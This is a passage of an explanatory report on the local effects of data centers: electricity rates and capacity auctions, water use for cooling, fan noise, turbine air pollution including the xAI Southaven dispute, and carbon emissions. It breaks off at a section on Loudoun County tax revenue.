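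By one study's estimate, every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. For the average household, that adds up to a reduction of about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. The study also found that greater commercial and industrial demand within a state went with lower residential prices, which is the opposite of what would happen if businesses were widely shifting costs onto households.

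They argue that this is because serving new customers cost less than the existing average. Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, had price increases close to the national average. California had few new data centers for its size but some of the steepest price increases, largely because of wildfires.

The 6 percent estimate warrants caution because highways also attract warehouses and factories, whose demand may have lowered rates too, and because the highway plan only weakly predicts data center growth. Watten and colleagues report that a test designed for weak predictors still rules out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. Still, the direction of the result matches Lawrence Berkeley's and seems more certain than its size.

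Studies of wholesale electricity prices, by contrast, suggest that data centers raise them. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates power plants hour by hour across 23 US regions. It estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. In its preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent in 2028. Regions with few data centers pay more too, because they trade power with regions that have many.

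Wholesale prices can rise while household rates stay flat, because a household also pays for poles, wires and other equipment whose cost barely changes with use. For example, if a household pays 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, 8 for power and 10 for the network, and data centers raise the wholesale price by 6.9 percent, the power charge rises by 0.55 cents. If data centers also increase electricity sales by 6 percent and the total cost of the network stays the same, the network charge falls by 0.57 cents, which almost exactly offsets the increase.

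That balance holds only while the network has room and new power plants are easy to build. Watten and colleagues state the second condition explicitly and warn that supply limits could reverse their result. Their data end in 2024, before PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so the study does not cover what happened to households once the auction ran short.

Texas may face the same reversal. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced Texas data centers with a combined demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest.

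In this model, the increase shrinks from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants near the data centers. It grows to 1.87 cents if the data centers do not share in the cost of transmission. Companies announce more projects than they build, so 1.64 cents is probably too high as a forecast for 2030, but it is a rough estimate of the increase if all the announced projects went ahead.

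There is less evidence about the areas immediately around data centers. E3 cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in some US counties after their first data center opened. Ryu and Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied grid congestion, which occurs when power lines are full and operators have to use more expensive plants. They found that a location's first data center added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to its congestion costs in the first year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That is less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and a utility usually spreads such costs across its whole territory, so households near the data center would pay no more of it than the utility's other households.

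### Large-load tariffs and minimum payments

Regulators can use large-load tariffs to protect households from the discount and early departure in the invented example. These tariffs usually base a data center's prices on the cost of service, require a minimum payment even if it uses less power than it reserved, and charge a fee for leaving early.

In Ohio, regulators approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less. Contracts last up to 12 years, including four years for building up demand. Once developers had to commit money, requests for connections fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which reduced the demand that AEP Ohio might have to plan for. It is not yet known whether this has lowered bills.

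In November 2025, Virginia's regulator created a new rate class for Dominion Energy customers that use 25 MW or more. They will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, but only 60 percent of the generating capacity. The lower minimum for generation leaves other customers with some of the risk if a data center uses much less power than planned. The new class takes effect in January 2027, so there are no results yet.

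Georgia's rules are looser. Since January 2025, Georgia Power has been allowed to set special terms for new customers above 100 MW, including minimum bills and longer contracts, but it must submit the contracts to the commission for review. Protection for households therefore depends on the terms of each contract and how closely the commissioners review them. Utilities usually keep the prices in such contracts confidential, so it is hard for residents to judge how well they are protected.

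Inside PJM, all of these arrangements can make a data center pay for the substations and lines its own utility builds, but they don't change the regional capacity auction. A data center in Ohio that meets every term of its contract still adds to PJM's demand forecast, and households in New Jersey still pay the higher capacity price.

### The White House pledge and a separate auction

Seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers' demand for energy and infrastructure. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers from the PJM region, praised the companies for signing and, in a later letter, described the pledge as requiring new data centers to bring their own new supply.

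A pledge is weaker than a tariff because households cannot enforce it, and regulators can enforce it only after writing its terms into a rule or contract. It also covers only the companies that signed it, and many data centers belong to developers that did not sign.

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reported a more basic objection from Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics. He argues that the companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules. The earlier example of the 5 MW data center shows why. The data center paid its own $1,500 in full, but existing customers still faced an extra $25,000 because its arrival raised the price of everything they bought.

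Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own power plants or, if they didn't, buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. In the example, the data center would then pay $300 per megawatt for its 5 MW, and everyone else would keep paying $50. This works only if the data centers' supply is new. If they bought up existing plants, the main auction would run short again, which is presumably why the state lawmakers insist on new capacity. The lawmakers also want PJM, in a shortage, to cut off data centers that lack their own supply before it cuts off other customers.

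PJM has chosen a more limited plan, asking federal regulators to approve an extra "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states acting to protect their retail customers from cost shifts. The lawmakers called the proposal incomplete because it leaves large users in the main auction.

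PJM's next main capacity auction is due in December 2026. State consumer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to postpone it until the forecast no longer includes data centers. Otherwise, they warn, it could lead to billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 19 November 2026).

Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, has cited local opposition as one reason to rethink the forecast. Its August letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), points to the "worsening climate for local approvals" of data centers and to PJM's stricter screening of proposed projects. PJM usually completes a new forecast in February. If it uses the old one for an auction in December, households could pay for capacity to serve data centers that county boards have already rejected.

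## Water use for cooling and for power

An operator can remove a data center's heat either by evaporating water or by using more electricity. A site that evaporates water can draw millions of gallons from a town's supply on a hot day. One that uses fans and chillers needs little water on site, but the power plants that supply it use more water. Much of the argument about water arises because people compare figures that measure different things.

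### How the heat leaves the building

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of cooling. First, air or a liquid carries heat away from the servers. The liquid circulates in a sealed loop, so this stage consumes almost no water. Second, the building releases the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, part of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air past the pipes. Many newer sites use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation on hot days.

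The term "closed-loop" often describes only the first stage of cooling, in which the same water recirculates past the servers. One large data center under construction in Indiana will use such a loop, but its operator has also secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. To assess a data center's water use, a council also needs to know how the heat leaves the building.

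Technology companies report that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year can be smaller. In Nevada, one company's site with mostly dry cooling needed 6.4 to 10.2 percent more energy for the same server load than its site with evaporative cooling.

### Withdrawn and consumed water

A data center's water withdrawal is all the water it takes, and its consumption is the part that does not return to the source, mostly because it evaporates. Han and colleagues found that data centers consume about 75 percent of what they withdraw, compared with roughly 12 percent for public water supplies. Withdrawal matters most to the utility, which has to build pipes large enough to deliver the water, while consumption matters most to towns downstream because it leaves less water for them.

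Gas, coal and nuclear power plants also use water, because they make steam to drive turbines and then have to cool it. Some older plants pass river water through once and return nearly all of it, warmer. Plants with cooling towers withdraw much less but evaporate more. Solar panels and wind turbines need very little water.

### The calculation for a 200 MW site

Operators express water efficiency as liters consumed on site per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity the servers use. The daily total is:

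power × 24 hours × liters per kWh

At full load, 200 MW of servers use 4.8 million kWh a day (200,000 kW × 24 hours). At 1 liter per kWh, the site consumes 4.8 million liters of water a day, about 1.3 million US gallons.

Actual rates vary widely. Han and colleagues compiled company averages for 2024 that range from 0.06 to 1.36 liters. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives a modeled US average of 0.36 liters for 2023 and about 1.8 for data centers built for AI.

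For a closed-loop site with dry coolers, 0.02 liters is a reasonable assumption. The same servers would then consume 96,000 liters (about 25,000 gallons) a day, or roughly 9 million gallons a year. This is consistent with Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much* (2026), in which some closed-loop operators claim to use less than 10 million gallons a year.

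*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), a paper by the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts average water consumption at thermal power plants at 0.47 gallons per kWh. This figure can be used to add the water consumed at power plants to the water used for cooling. In the table, the dry-cooled site is assumed to need 10 percent more electricity.

| 200 MW site, million gallons a day | On site | At power plants | Total |
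|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers, 1 liter per kWh | 1.27 | 2.26 | 3.52 |
| Closed loop with dry coolers, 0.02 liters per kWh | 0.03 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

Experts quoted in *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (Landers 2026) warn that cutting water use at OpenAI's Georgia site will raise it at power plants. They are right, but in this example the increase is less than a fifth of the water saved on site. The increase depends on the local grid. In the Pacific Northwest, where reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose a lot of water to evaporation, ITIF puts consumption at 2.1 gallons per kWh. At that rate, generating the extra electricity would consume about four-fifths of the water saved.

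The evaporative site would consume about 463 million gallons a year, or 1,420 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000, used 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's supply, according to Gioino (2026), in *America’s data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*. The evaporative site would take about a third of a supply that size.

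The site's water use looks smaller next to that of golf and farming. It equals that of nearly three Arizona golf courses, if each uses about 500 acre-feet a year, as the Arizona Republic's comparisons imply. The same amount would irrigate about 240 acres of desert alfalfa, assuming the crop takes 6 feet of water a year. An evaporatively cooled data center built on a larger alfalfa field could therefore use less water than the crop it replaced. But a farmer can leave fields dry in a drought, while a data center needs cooling every day. Newsha Ajami, a Stanford researcher, told KJZZ (2025) that data centers resemble "permanent crops" for this reason.

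### The national estimate

The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that US data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, plus 211 billion at the power plants that supply their electricity. ITIF calculates that the two together are less than 1 percent of US water consumption. The laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), revised the electricity figures but not the water figures.

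The on-site figure is fairly consistent with company data. The twelve operators that Han and colleagues examined consumed about 11 billion gallons in 2024. They account for 86 percent of the server load at hyperscale companies and 22 percent of the load at firms that rent out data center space. If the remaining companies use water at similar rates, the total is about 21 billion gallons.

The power plant figure is much less certain. ITIF points out that the laboratory counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which also serve other purposes such as irrigation and flood control. At ITIF's average for thermal plants, the 192 terawatt-hours that data centers used in 2024 would have taken about 90 billion gallons. A Harvard analysis of 472 large data centers, described in the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), attributes about three gallons to power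 generation for every gallon used in cooling, compared with twelve in the laboratory's estimate. Morrison and Moore's *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included*, an analysis from a clean energy advocacy group, puts the figure at roughly one or two gallons. The ratio depends so much on the power plants involved that a national average is not a safe guide to a single site.

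Han and colleagues project that on-site water consumption will reach 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if efficiency stays at its 2024 level, and about half that if efficiency improves quickly. The higher range would be 4 to 7 percent of all water consumed from US public systems.

### Why a small share can strain one place

National water totals do not show whether a particular town has enough. Public systems have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, and many have little spare capacity. The last federal survey to measure this, in 2006, found an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day in systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people. Han and colleagues estimate that 200 MW of servers with evaporative cooling need 1 to 5 million gallons on a peak day, and more in hot climates.

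Annual totals don't show these peaks. Microsoft requested capacity for 700,000 gallons a day at a planned Wisconsin site that would use only about 23,000 on average. In West Des Moines, Iowa, one data center used 4.3 times as much water in its highest month as in an average month. The local utility announced in 2022 that it would consider further data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

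Building more water capacity costs money and takes years. In 2025, a project in Newton County, east of Atlanta, requested about 6 million gallons a day, more than the existing system could supply. Unless the county finds outside funding, upgrades for industrial demand and other growth could raise its water rates by 33 percent over two years. Rates usually rise about 2 percent a year.

Evaporation also affects people outside the county. *Georgia officials discuss water use amid data center growth* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that metro Atlanta's water planners have discussed how cooling systems affect river flows downstream. Their district includes the Chattahoochee River and the headwaters of the Flint River, and the two rivers meet at the Florida line.

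### What the records show in Georgia

After residents of Fayette County, south of Atlanta, complained of low water pressure in 2025, the water utility found that it had not been properly billing two large connections at a data center campus built by QTS. The company had used more than 29 million gallons. The utility wrote in a letter that use at the site "significantly exceeds the peak volume originally approved by staff."

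The county blamed the missing bills on its switch to new meters, and QTS paid $147,474. At the construction rate the county quoted, that covers about 23 million gallons, less than the published figure of 29 million.

The bill covered roughly one year, so 29 million gallons averages about 79,000 a day, or half a percent of what the county produces. That is unlikely to lower pressure across the county, though short bursts of heavy use could affect streets on the same main. QTS denies causing the problem. It attributes the high use to construction work such as mixing concrete and controlling dust, and expects the finished campus to use about as much water as four households. The meter readings do not disprove that forecast, but construction will last another three to five years, and the approved volume was already wrong for this stage.

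Families near a Meta data center in Newton County have reported failing wells and sediment in their appliances. Meta commissioned a study that found no connection. Well levels measured independently before and after construction would be better evidence than either account.

Farther east, developers plan 12 data center projects along the Savannah River, with a combined demand of 6,325 MW. *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that academic experts expect the projects to consume at least 20 million gallons of water a day, mostly through power plants. That is only 0.13 gallons per kWh at full load. At ITIF's average for thermal plants, the total would be about 71 million gallons a day, though some of the power will come from plants on other rivers.

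Georgia Power plans to expand Plant McIntosh, a gas plant eight miles from OpenAI's site. The company told Van Brimmer that the plant consumes about 6 million gallons of water a day and has a permit for 70 million, so there is enough for the expansion. That comparison may overstate the spare capacity, because the permit appears to limit withdrawals, and a plant can withdraw far more than it consumes.

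### What the estimates show in Arizona

Most figures for data center water use in Arizona are estimates. Ceres, a nonprofit that advises investors on sustainability, estimated that data centers in the Phoenix area use about 385 million gallons a year on site, Grist reported. Ceres' estimate including power generation is 10,078 acre-feet, or about 3.3 billion gallons, according to the Arizona Republic, so power plants account for nearly nine-tenths of the water.

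Another firm, Bluefield Research, estimated that data centers across the state took 10,200 acre-feet from local water systems alone in 2025, more than eight times Ceres' on-site figure. Bluefield's wider coverage explains little of the difference, because most of Arizona's large data centers are near Phoenix. Neither firm had meter readings from every site, because the companies rarely publish them. Hager (2026) notes in *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* that utilities do not have to report much about their power plants' water use either.

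The best-documented recent dispute in Tucson involved only about 650,000 gallons of water, as much as six or seven households use in a year. The city council had refused to take part in Project Blue, a data center complex just outside the city, and the city had explicitly declined to supply it with water. In spring 2026, the city found that a contractor had obtained the water through a city meter and trucked it to the site to control dust. The developer said it had a permit for temporary water. The city replied that the contractor had only applied for a meter, for use inside the city's service area, and demanded that the developer replace the water.

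### Is the complaint exaggerated?

Grist found that industrial water use in Phoenix has been level for several years, although the area has one of the country's largest groups of data centers. If data centers were draining regional supplies, the effect should show there, because the city is in a desert and the Colorado River is shrinking. Even if data centers' on-site use grew tenfold, as Ceres projects, it would be less than half a percent of the region's total. "There's not a hair-on-fire context right now," said Sarah Porter, a water policy expert at Arizona State University. Researchers interviewed in Tucson Weekly's *No Extra Water* (2026) also do not blame data centers for the cuts in Colorado River deliveries.

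New cooling technology is also reducing on-site water use. According to ITIF, Nvidia's newest servers can be cooled with liquid as warm as 113°F, a temperature dry coolers can reach even in warm climates. Microsoft has promised that all its future data centers in Arizona will use zero-water cooling. ITIF suspects that some opponents raise water concerns mainly as a legal route to delay projects they dislike for other reasons.

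This argument is convincing for the Phoenix region as a whole, but it leaves out the water used by power plants. Adding Ceres' projection of 14.5 billion gallons a year for power brings the total to about 18 billion. That is still around 2 percent of the region's use, but some of the plants are in rural areas and may draw on the same groundwater as household wells.

The argument is also much weaker for small water systems. Newton County could not meet one project's request for water, and The Dalles supplied a quarter of its water to one company. Porter herself sees a risk in committing water to a data center when the city may later want that water for another business.

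Data centers' low water use is partly a response to local opposition. Project Blue's developer switched to a zero-water design after residents protested and Tucson rejected the project. Without such complaints, more sites would probably use evaporative cooling, because it is often cheaper.

Some industry claims are exaggerated too. Trade groups cite a 2024 Virginia study to say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku compared 65 facilities with federal survey data and found that 91 percent withdrew more than the average large office building's 18,000 gallons a day. The median facility withdrew 121,000. Their sample relies heavily on Google and Microsoft and covers sites worldwide, so it doesn't refute the Virginia finding for Virginia, but it shows that a council cannot assume a large new site will use as little water as an office building.

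### What a developer and utility would have to disclose

Cooley and Shimabuku want operators to publish monthly withdrawals and consumption, daily peaks, water sources and cooling methods for each site. ITIF, which is much less worried about water, also supports mandatory disclosure for individual facilities. For a particular proposal, five facts would settle most of the dispute:

- how the building releases its heat, and above what outdoor temperature it starts to evaporate water
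- the most water it may take in a day, during construction and afterward, compared with what the utility can spare on its hottest day
- where the water comes from, and how much returns to the same river or aquifer
- which power plants will supply the extra electricity, and how much water they consume
- monthly meter readings once work begins, with a penalty for exceeding the approved peak

The first four would let a council judge the project before it votes, and the meter readings would show whether the forecast was right. The federal government recently began publishing monthly water data for individual power plants, which should make the fourth easier to check.

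Water utilities hold many of the other figures, but residents may have to fight to get them, as the campaigners in Uruguay did. In The Dalles, a newspaper requested records of Google's water use. The city sued the newspaper, arguing that the records were a trade secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit. Fayette County's letter to QTS became public only after a local attorney running for the county commission requested it and posted it on Facebook.

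## Noise and air pollution near the site

Residents can measure a data center's noise with a phone, but the readings can mislead because the usual decibel scale gives little weight to the low hum behind most complaints. Air pollution near a site depends mainly on its power supply. A site on the grid runs diesel generators only during tests and outages, while one that burns gas to generate its own electricity can pollute like a power plant.

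### Where the hum comes from

Most of the steady noise comes from the fans that blow heat out of the building. Every passing blade sends out a small pulse of pressure, so a fan's pitch in hertz (Hz, cycles per second) is:

number of blades × turns per minute ÷ 60

A six-blade cooling fan turning 1,180 times a minute hums at 118 Hz, a little more than an octave below middle C. Transformers on the US grid hum at 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the current. Diesel generators are loud but rarely run. Gas turbines can whine and rumble day and night.

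Bray and Dominici (2026) reviewed the public record on data center noise in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*. Where pitch analyses existed, the noise was usually between 70 and 140 Hz. The exception was CyrusOne's site in Chandler, which had a mosquito-like hum at 630 to 1,000 Hz.

### Why a hum can disturb people within the limit

Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA). People hear low-pitched sounds less well than high-pitched ones, so A-weighting subtracts about 16 decibels at 125 Hz and 26 at 63 Hz. Under a 55 dBA limit, a site could produce a 125 Hz hum of 71 decibels and still comply.

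Such a hum can bother people more than its dBA level suggests. Walls and windows block low frequencies least, so the hum gets indoors more easily than higher-pitched sounds. It also continues at night, when there is less traffic to mask it. A steady tone is more annoying than mixed noise of the same level, and international standards add 3 to 6 decibels to the rating of a noise with a clear tone.

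C-weighted decibels (dBC) barely discount low frequencies. Under a German standard, a dBA reading alone is inadequate if the dBC reading is about 20 or more decibels higher.

### How noise falls with distance

Sound from a small source spreads over four times the area each time the distance doubles, which lowers the level by about 6 decibels. So 70 decibels at 50 meters becomes 64 at 100 meters, 58 at 200 and 52 at 400. Most people hear a drop of 10 decibels as half as loud.

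The rule works only at distances that are large compared with the size of the source. At a Microsoft data center in Sydney, consultants measured 75 to 77 dBA one meter from an enclosed diesel generator. The rule predicts about 50 dBA at 20 meters and 40 at 60 meters, but they measured 52 to 58 between those distances. Close to a long row of fans, the level falls by only about 3 decibels per doubling of distance. If that continued, a level of 70 decibels at 50 meters would fall only to 61 at 400 meters.

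Weather and terrain also affect how much noise reaches homes. On a clear, still night, warm air above cooler ground can bend sound down toward houses. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) simulated one site and found that steep ground on either side of a nearby river was more exposed to noise, while the terrain sheltered places farther away.

### Measurements near operating data centers

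The best-documented US case is Great Oak, a subdivision beside Amazon data centers in Prince William County, Virginia. After residents complained about the noise, Amazon refitted the fans, which the community estimated cost $30 million. Noise fell from about 58–65 dBA to 48–55 dBA. These figures are approximate because residents took many of the readings with their own meters.

In April 2025, after the refit, an acoustics consultant monitored noise in the neighborhood for the county over four and a half days. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) found that the dBA level mostly followed traffic. At low frequencies, one street was 2 to 4 decibels louder than another he used as a traffic baseline, and he attributed the difference to the data center.

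Nelson also recorded a 55 Hz tone at every location. He estimated it at 39 decibels indoors, or 14 dBA, which is below the 30 dBA recommended for sleep, but he thought residents could probably hear it. He considered the indoor noise tolerable and suggested that years of louder noise might have made people more sensitive. If the tone comes from the data center, his baseline street also got noise from it, and the figure of 2 to 4 decibels is too low.

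In Sterling, also in Northern Virginia, a county supervisor measured 51 to 53 dBA at the property line of a home near a site that runs on gas turbines. That is within the local limit of 55 dBA, but residents still report a hum and vibration.

Sound walls have worked less well than the Great Oak fans because low frequencies bend around them. A $7 million wall does little to muffle the noise from the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers one of Elon Musk's AI data centers, according to Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The mayor says the plant now complies with the city's requests, but residents dispute this.

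Before construction, a council has only the developer's model to judge noise by. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) predicts 45 to 49 dBA at four locations near a proposed site in Kentucky, with the emergency generators running. Bray and Dominici estimate that such models can realistically be off by 5 to 8 decibels at homes, so a predicted 49 dBA could turn out to be 57. A dBA total also doesn't show how much of the sound is low-frequency hum.

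Neighbors of data centers have reported headaches, vertigo and poor sleep, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study that compared residents' health with measured data center noise. Research links traffic noise to annoyance and disturbed sleep, and studies of low-frequency noise consistently find that it annoys people. Data centers could therefore plausibly disturb sleep, but nobody knows how often or at what noise level.

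### Diesel backup generators

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles, which raise the risk of early death. Diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as gas-fired power plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*.

State air permits usually cap how much a site's generators may run or emit in a year. Federal rules allow up to 50 hours a year of non-emergency use but set no enforceable time limit on use during outages, according to EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks*.

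Data center generators usually emit far less than their permits allow. In 2023, those in Virginia emitted about 7 percent of the permitted amount, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the health cost at about $200 million. EESI estimates that the cost would be $2.2 billion to $3 billion a year if Northern Virginia's generators emitted the full permitted amount, as they might in a very long blackout. Seven percent of that is $150 million to $210 million, so the two estimates are consistent.

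### Gas turbines as the main power supply

A large gas plant normally needs an air permit before construction starts, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls. For NOx, that often means selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. SCR can remove 90 percent or more of the NOx, though a little ammonia escapes. Turbines also emit fine particles and formaldehyde.

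Federal standards are looser for turbines that stay in one place for no more than 24 months. Eligible new ones may emit up to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, while selective catalytic reduction can lower emissions to 2 parts per million. The looser limit gives developers who cannot wait for a grid connection a reason to use trailer-mounted turbines.

### The dispute over xAI in Memphis and Southaven

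Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, built two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It ran some gas turbines at Colossus 1 without permits. After lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice of a lawsuit, the company removed those turbines and obtained permits for the remaining 15, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents the NAACP.

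Power for Colossus 2 comes from Southaven, just across the state line. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there needed no permit because they were on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. The company brought in 18 that August. It had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by July (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said temporary turbines above the emissions thresholds need permits. It has since said it is considering "regulatory flexibilities," according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reported that Mississippi's regulator said the EPA's new rule did not change the exemption under state law.

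On 10 March, the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines at the same site (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides (NOx). The NAACP and two other groups appealed the permit on 9 April (NAACP, 2026).

Days later, the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the temporary turbines. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Its lawyers argue that a turbine on a trailer is still "stationary" under federal law if it does not propel itself. In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon uses Grok, the chatbot xAI trains at Colossus 2.

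The court refused on 19 October, holding that the government cannot dismiss a citizens' suit on its own authority (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she agreed that the state had told xAI it needed no permit, but ruled that the state's view did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source. The case can now proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

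xAI and the state agreed on 30 July that the company would remove the temporary turbines in stages, the last by July 2027. Thirteen may stay beyond the original 12 months because the permanent turbines are late. The Clarke County Tribune reported that the company had shut down 11 of the 69 by the end of August. Removing the rest would probably not end the claim for penalties.

The company says it is adding selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and quieter equipment, and that monitoring shows the air meets EPA standards (Memphis Flyer, 2026). Residents have filed class actions in both states over the noise. The June complaint alleges that noise and vibration from the plant disrupt sleep (Mississippi Free Press, *Southaven Residents Sue xAI*, 2026).

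### What satellites detected around Southaven

The company's statement about air quality is hard to check because the nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, is about 25 kilometers away. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide levels above the plant with levels there on the same days in earlier years and with levels at 655 other urban locations.

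From April to July 2026, the pollutant level within 5 kilometers of the turbines rose, relative to the surrounding area, by an amount equal to about half its earlier average. No other location had such an unusual increase. The increase grew as turbines arrived and extended downwind, and neither nearby power plants nor earlier construction could explain it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two-thirds are in Tennessee, and 76 percent of all residents in the area are Black.

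A satellite measures the total amount of a gas in the lower atmosphere, not its concentration in the air people breathe. The study shows convincingly that the turbines polluted the area, but it doesn't show whether the air at street level broke a federal standard.

Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78 percent of the plant's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxide emissions. Fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths the researchers attribute to the plant. On a new turbine, the benefits of SCR would be about one and a half times its cost over 30 years, but less than a fifth of its cost over one year. A regulator that considers only a turbine's short stay at one site could therefore reject SCR even when it is worthwhile over the turbine's working life.

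### Modeled health costs

Health estimates for data centers come from a chain of models. Researchers estimate the emissions, simulate where the pollution travels, apply a death rate from earlier studies, and assign a dollar value to each death. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines cause 4.4 deaths a year, which they value at $49 million, or roughly $11 million per death. Using a different study for the death rate raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year.

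Both figures count only the particles that form from NOx, often far downwind. They leave out ozone, the particles that turbines emit directly, and asthma from nitrogen dioxide, so the full toll is probably higher. But the turbines' electricity replaces power from elsewhere. In the main model, the turbines do about as much damage per megawatt-hour as grid power when sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because the grid still includes coal plants. SCR would make the turbines cleaner than the grid.

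*Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) reported an estimate of $25 billion a year in health and climate damage nationwide from the power plants that supply data centers. Only $3.7 billion of that is attributed to AI, according to Particle News' *New Research Puts Data Centers’ Annual Health and Climate Costs*. Much of the health damage therefore occurs around or downwind of power plants, not beside the data centers.

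The health cost of data center air pollution depends heavily on the local grid. Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023* puts that cost at up to $266 million a year by 2028 in California, where electricity is cleaner than average.

### Climate emissions

Generating the electricity that US data centers used in 2024 emitted an estimated 70 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, or around 1 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, based on the US grid average of roughly 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. This estimate excludes emissions from construction and chip manufacturing.

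Technology companies reply that they are among the largest corporate buyers of clean power. Their long contracts give developers income to borrow against, so some plants get built that otherwise would not. Microsoft's 20-year contract, for example, supports the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The argument is strongest when a contract adds new supply on the same grid during the hours when the data center needs it. A company that matches its annual use with solar power still needs another source at night.

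In the first half of 2026, US gas power capacity in development to directly supply data centers nearly doubled to 189 GW, though developers may never build much of it.

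## Tax revenue, tax breaks, jobs and home values

A data center's noise and exhaust affect its neighbors, while its property tax benefits the whole county. Supporters argue that few other buildings generate so much tax revenue while needing so few public services. The servers are usually worth far more than the building, and a data center brings few new residents, so it adds few children to the schools and little traffic once construction ends. The argument is strong for county budgets but much weaker for states, because most states waive the sales tax on the servers.

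### What Loudoun County collects

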